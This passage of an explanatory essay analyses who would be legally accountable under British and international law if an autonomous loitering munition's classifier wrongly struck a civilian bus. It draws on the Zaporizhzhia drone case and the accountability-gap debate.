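Engineers could test whether the update caused the mistake by running both versions of the classifier on the munition's last pictures and checking whether the old one recognised the bus. Without the pictures, an otherwise strong case against the person who released the update could fail for lack of proof that it caused the deaths.

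### The test report was wrong

The major and the MOD might both have relied on a supplier's report that gave the mislabelling rate as 0.2% when it was 2%.

If the supplier's manager invented the figure to win the contract, that is fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Since September 2025, a large company can also be guilty of an offence if an employee commits fraud for its benefit and the company lacked reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. An Army officer who knew the figure was false and adopted the report anyway would be guilty of making a false official record, because under the Armed Forces Act a person who adopts someone else's record counts as having made it.

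These are offences of dishonesty, so a sentence would not directly depend on the 11 deaths. They also don't cover honest mistakes. The testers might have forgotten to include buses, or used too many pictures of the same few vehicles, and the MOD official who accepted the report might have lacked the training to notice. A good expert would have caught each error, but a jury might well decide that none was bad enough for manslaughter.

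The testers could not be guilty of helping the major commit a war crime either, because the major did not commit one.

### Nobody made a mistake

The last version is the one where it is hardest to say who would answer. The Army had accepted a rate of one wrong attack in 1,000 missions, and this was one of those attacks. The testers were honest, nobody had changed the software, and the major stayed within the limits.

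No individual would be guilty of anything on these facts, and it's hard to see who deserves to be. But someone chose the error rate. A general who planned to use ten thousand munitions would have expected about ten wrong attacks. A prosecutor might argue that the general was aware that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events.

That would be true, but it would not make the general a war criminal. Anyone who plans a bombing campaign knows that some bombs will miss. The prosecution would still have to show that the general made civilians the object of an attack, or that the expected harm was clearly excessive. The better questions are whether the Army had a less dangerous way to destroy the tanks and whether one in 1,000 was a defensible figure. An inquiry or a parliamentary committee could ask these questions, but a criminal court is badly placed to do so.

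### Britain's responsibility as a state

The UK accepts that it can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. It told the UN in 2024 that states are responsible for internationally wrongful acts, including the unlawful use of weapons. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone proves which officer was at fault, and Additional Protocol I requires a party to a conflict to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it.

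Somebody has to prove a violation. That would be fairly easy if the major ignored the operating instructions. It would be harder if the MOD relied on a false report, because they would have to show that the MOD should have checked it. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the munition still hit the bus, there may have been no violation, and so no duty to pay.

The victims normally depend on their own government to make the claim. If the bus was in a country that Britain was helping to defend, that government might prefer not to. States also settle such claims without admitting liability. In 1999, American aircraft targeted the wrong building in Belgrade and bombed the Chinese embassy. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and $28 million for the damage. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

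### Suing the Ministry of Defence

The victims' families could sue the Ministry of Defence (MOD) in the English courts for negligence or under the Human Rights Act 1998. The MOD would probably claim combat immunity, the rule that it owes no duty of care for what its forces do in battle.

The Supreme Court limited that immunity in 2013 in *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, a case that soldiers and bereaved families brought over equipment and training in Iraq. According to Solicitors Journal's *Soldiers' Iraq damages claims can go ahead, Supreme Court rules*, Lord Hope held that courts should interpret the immunity narrowly and not extend it to failures at an earlier stage, such as decisions about fitting equipment to tanks. The court's summary, held by The National Archives, specifically excludes planning and preparation for operations from the immunity.

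This helps the families if the fault lay in an update or a test report, since somebody made the decisions behind it months earlier, far from the fighting. But the claimants in *Smith* were British soldiers and their relatives. The MOD trained and equipped those soldiers, and a court might not find that it owed the same duty to foreign bus passengers.

The MOD has another defence against foreign claimants, called Crown act of state. In 2017 the Supreme Court used it to bar claims by men whom British or American forces had detained in Iraq and Afghanistan. The court reasoned, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017), that the claims arose from inherently governmental acts in foreign military operations. An attack on an enemy tank column is at least as governmental as detention. However, the Human Rights Law Centre's *UK Supreme Court finds that the “Crown act of state” doctrine bars certain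 claims* describes the defence as narrowly confined. Choosing pictures to train a classifier does not look much like an act of state, so the families would do best to sue over the software rather than the launch.

A human rights claim depends on whether the passengers were within Britain's jurisdiction when they died. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that people in an area of active fighting between armies are generally not within the attacking state's jurisdiction. In 2025 it took a broader view of jurisdiction when it ruled on Russia's planned attacks in Ukraine, so the outcome of a claim over a British strike is uncertain.

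For operations overseas, the families would also usually need to bring a claim over a death within three years and a human rights claim within one year. Judges can extend both limits, but only up to a final deadline. According to official guidance on the Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021, the final deadline for a claim over a death is six years from the death or from when the claimant learned the key facts, whichever is later. For a human rights claim, it is six years from the attack or 12 months from when the claimant first knew of it, whichever is later.

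These rules apply to foreign civilians as well as soldiers. If a family learned seven years after the attack that the munition was British, it could sue over the death until year 13 at the latest, but would have to bring a human rights claim by year eight. Under the 2021 Act, the 12 months for a human rights claim start when the family knew, or ought to have known, that the MOD was responsible. If several allies were flying similar drones over the district, there could be a long argument about when the family ought to have known.

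### Can anyone sue the supplier?

The MOD could sue the supplier for breach of contract if the munition did not perform as promised, but defence contracts often cap what a supplier has to pay. The MOD's own loss might also be small, perhaps one munition and the cost of an investigation.

The families have no contract with the supplier, but they could claim that the product was defective or that the testing was careless. An English court would normally apply the law of the country where the bus was hit. The supplier would reply that the MOD wrote the specification, accepted the evidence and chose where to use the weapon. That defence is strong if the major launched the munition outside its tested conditions, but weak if the supplier's own report was false.

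A corporate manslaughter prosecution would fail whatever the cause, because the offence generally requires the fatal injury to happen in the United Kingdom.

### How an attack on the bus would come to light

All of this depends on somebody finding out what happened to the bus. The munition destroys itself, the major has no video and the crew may move on within the hour, so the first evidence might come from survivors, a local journalist or a satellite picture.

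A commanding officer who learns of circumstances suggesting a serious offence must make sure the service police know. The head of each service police force has a legal duty to try to keep its investigations free from improper interference, including from senior officers. But if everyone believes the software made a mistake, the commanding officer may see no sign of an offence to report. The MOD might then hold only a service inquiry, whose purpose is to learn lessons, not to decide guilt.

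The service police would also have to get the evidence before it was lost or deleted. A public inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by British special forces in Afghanistan has examined the permanent deletion of files from a special forces server in 2016, shortly before military police were due to copy it. An investigation of the munition would rely even more on computer records, because no soldier would have seen the bus.

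The launcher could easily record the software version, the search area, the settings and who approved the launch. Just before impact, the munition could also send back a few still pictures and the classifier's confidence scores, which would need far less bandwidth than live video. Jamming would sometimes block these transmissions, and sending them could help an enemy find the launch team, so the Army's records would have some gaps however carefully it designed the system.

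The Armed Forces Act makes it an offence to tamper with an official document, or to leave out a record that one has a duty to make, with intent to deceive. The offence of leaving out a record applies to a launch log only if someone has a duty to keep it. If the MOD made complete launch records a condition of using the munition, an officer who left one out to hide a mistake could face two years in prison.

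### Who counts the dead?

The MOD's records of civilian harm are poor. Its own consultant found that the ministry had no central register of harm or allegations, and Overton, of the charity Action on Armed Violence, repeated the criticism in November 2026.

The MOD has long said that it works hard to avoid civilian deaths and examines credible reports of them. For years, it said publicly that British strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria had killed one civilian, a person on a motorbike in 2018, while killing or wounding thousands of fighters. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and several journalists have identified other civilian deaths that they think British strikes probably caused.

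The RAF may have been unusually careful, but a ratio of one to several thousand is hard to believe in a campaign that included the battle for Mosul, a crowded city. Aircrews can see that a building has collapsed but not who was inside it. This problem would be worse for the munition, because no crew would be watching. If the Army counted only the mistakes it could see, checking less would make the weapon seem more accurate.

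A central register could combine launch records with reports from hospitals, journalists and local people, and keep each case open until someone had checked it. One report of a burned-out bus might mean little, but three such reports from places where the same version of the software had been searching for targets would be a good reason to stop using that version.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

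The closest real case is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation published that August. Russian operators launched about six small drones at a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One drone probably chose the station's propane tanks as its target by itself, but it missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. A 19-year-old student and two men died of their injuries.

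Ukrainian investigators gave several reasons for believing that nobody was steering the drones. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none was transmitting. They carried small Nvidia computers, one of which was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its terrain images and the code listing the kinds of target it had been trained to attack. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

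The evidence is good but incomplete, and it comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw two drones from the attack that had failed to explode, and the published pictures do not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. A missing antenna proves that no operator could intervene, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The claim that the drones were autonomous therefore rests mainly on the code, which outsiders have not been able to examine.

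Even if the account is completely right, this case differs from the bus case. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city, so a war crimes prosecutor would first ask whether the station was a lawful target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. The deaths seem to have come from bad flying rather than from software that mistook civilians for a military target.

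The case is more useful as a lesson about evidence. Investigators could read the computer because the Russians had not encrypted it and because some of the drones did not explode. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one whose operator has already picked the target. Britain would have good reasons to encrypt its munition, but then only the MOD or the supplier could read the computer in the wreckage, and foreign investigators would have to take their word for what it contained.

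### Is there an accountability gap?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. He argued that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, the programmers are not responsible if they warned that the machine might attack the wrong target, and the commander is not responsible if the machine's choices do not follow from the commander's orders. He argued that the machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be unethical to send such weapons to war.

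Sparrow had in mind machines that learn from experience and act for their own reasons. The loitering munition is much simpler. Its software is fixed at launch, its error rate is roughly known, and a person sets the area it searches. A commander who understands this cannot fairly describe an attack as the machine's decision.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes a legal version of the argument. A robot cannot have a guilty mind, and its commander usually lacks the intent that a crime requires. Command responsibility does not apply either, because it depends on a subordinate's crime. Civil claims tend to fail because governments and contractors have immunities and defects are hard to prove. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its civil law examples were mainly American, but British law produces similar results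 in the case of the bus.

*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) described the gap as a mismatch between legal and moral responsibility. That fairly describes the test report case, where the testers might feel terrible, and perhaps should, without having committed an offence.

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that the state always remains responsible. State responsibility matters to the victims' families, who may care more about an apology and compensation than about a court martial. But the UK owes nothing under international law unless the attack was wrongful, and compensation paid by the Treasury gives the person who releases the weapon's next software update little reason to be careful.

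They also reply that a human chooses to deploy the weapon. That is a good answer to Sparrow, and it gives good grounds for holding a major responsible if he ignored the instructions, but not if he followed them and relied on a false report.

Their best reply is that mistakes with ordinary weapons often leave nobody criminally liable either. In 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in American jets to bomb two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, believing only insurgents were nearby. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed the case because Klein had not known civilians were there, and German courts rejected the families' claims for damages. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted nobody, because it concluded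 none of them had known they were attacking a hospital.

The gap is therefore not new, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not close it. But prosecutors could ask Klein what he had believed about the people around the tankers and whether he had good reason to, whereas nobody held any belief about the bus. Investigators would have to reconstruct the choices of people who had never heard of the place where it was hit, and some of those people would work for a private company.

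Some reforms would help with both kinds of weapon. Parliament could make it an offence to cause civilian deaths by recklessly deploying or certifying a weapon, which would cover civil servants and suppliers as well as officers. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody was at fault. This is the only proposal here that would help victims' families much when the tests were honest and everyone followed the rules. It would also give the MOD a financial reason to lower the error rate.

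### A person is always accountable, but which one?

The United Kingdom told UN talks in 2023 that accountability "cannot be transferred to a machine". This is legally correct, because no British court could convict a weapon, and an officer could not escape a charge by blaming the weapon's classifier.

Britain holds operators, commanders and advisers accountable, but they could number dozens for a single launch, and this does not identify who should answer for the civilian deaths. In its 2024 submission, the United Kingdom added that managing a weapon throughout its life should not shift command accountability onto developers, who would instead work to a specification that lets the user rely on the weapon.

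That is a sensible division as long as the weapon meets its specification. If it doesn't, the major is still accountable for explaining the launch, and can explain it fully, because the reported rate was 0.2%, the area was within limits and the reconnaissance was recent. The British statement gives no guidance on who has to explain next. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, and the major could easily become one.

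The MOD could reduce that danger by recording, for each version of the munition, who judged the test evidence, who released the software and who accepted the error rate. The launch record would show who chose the area and the time. Being named in these records would not by itself make anyone guilty. But after the attack on the bus, investigators would know whom to question about each decision and could trace people other than the major.
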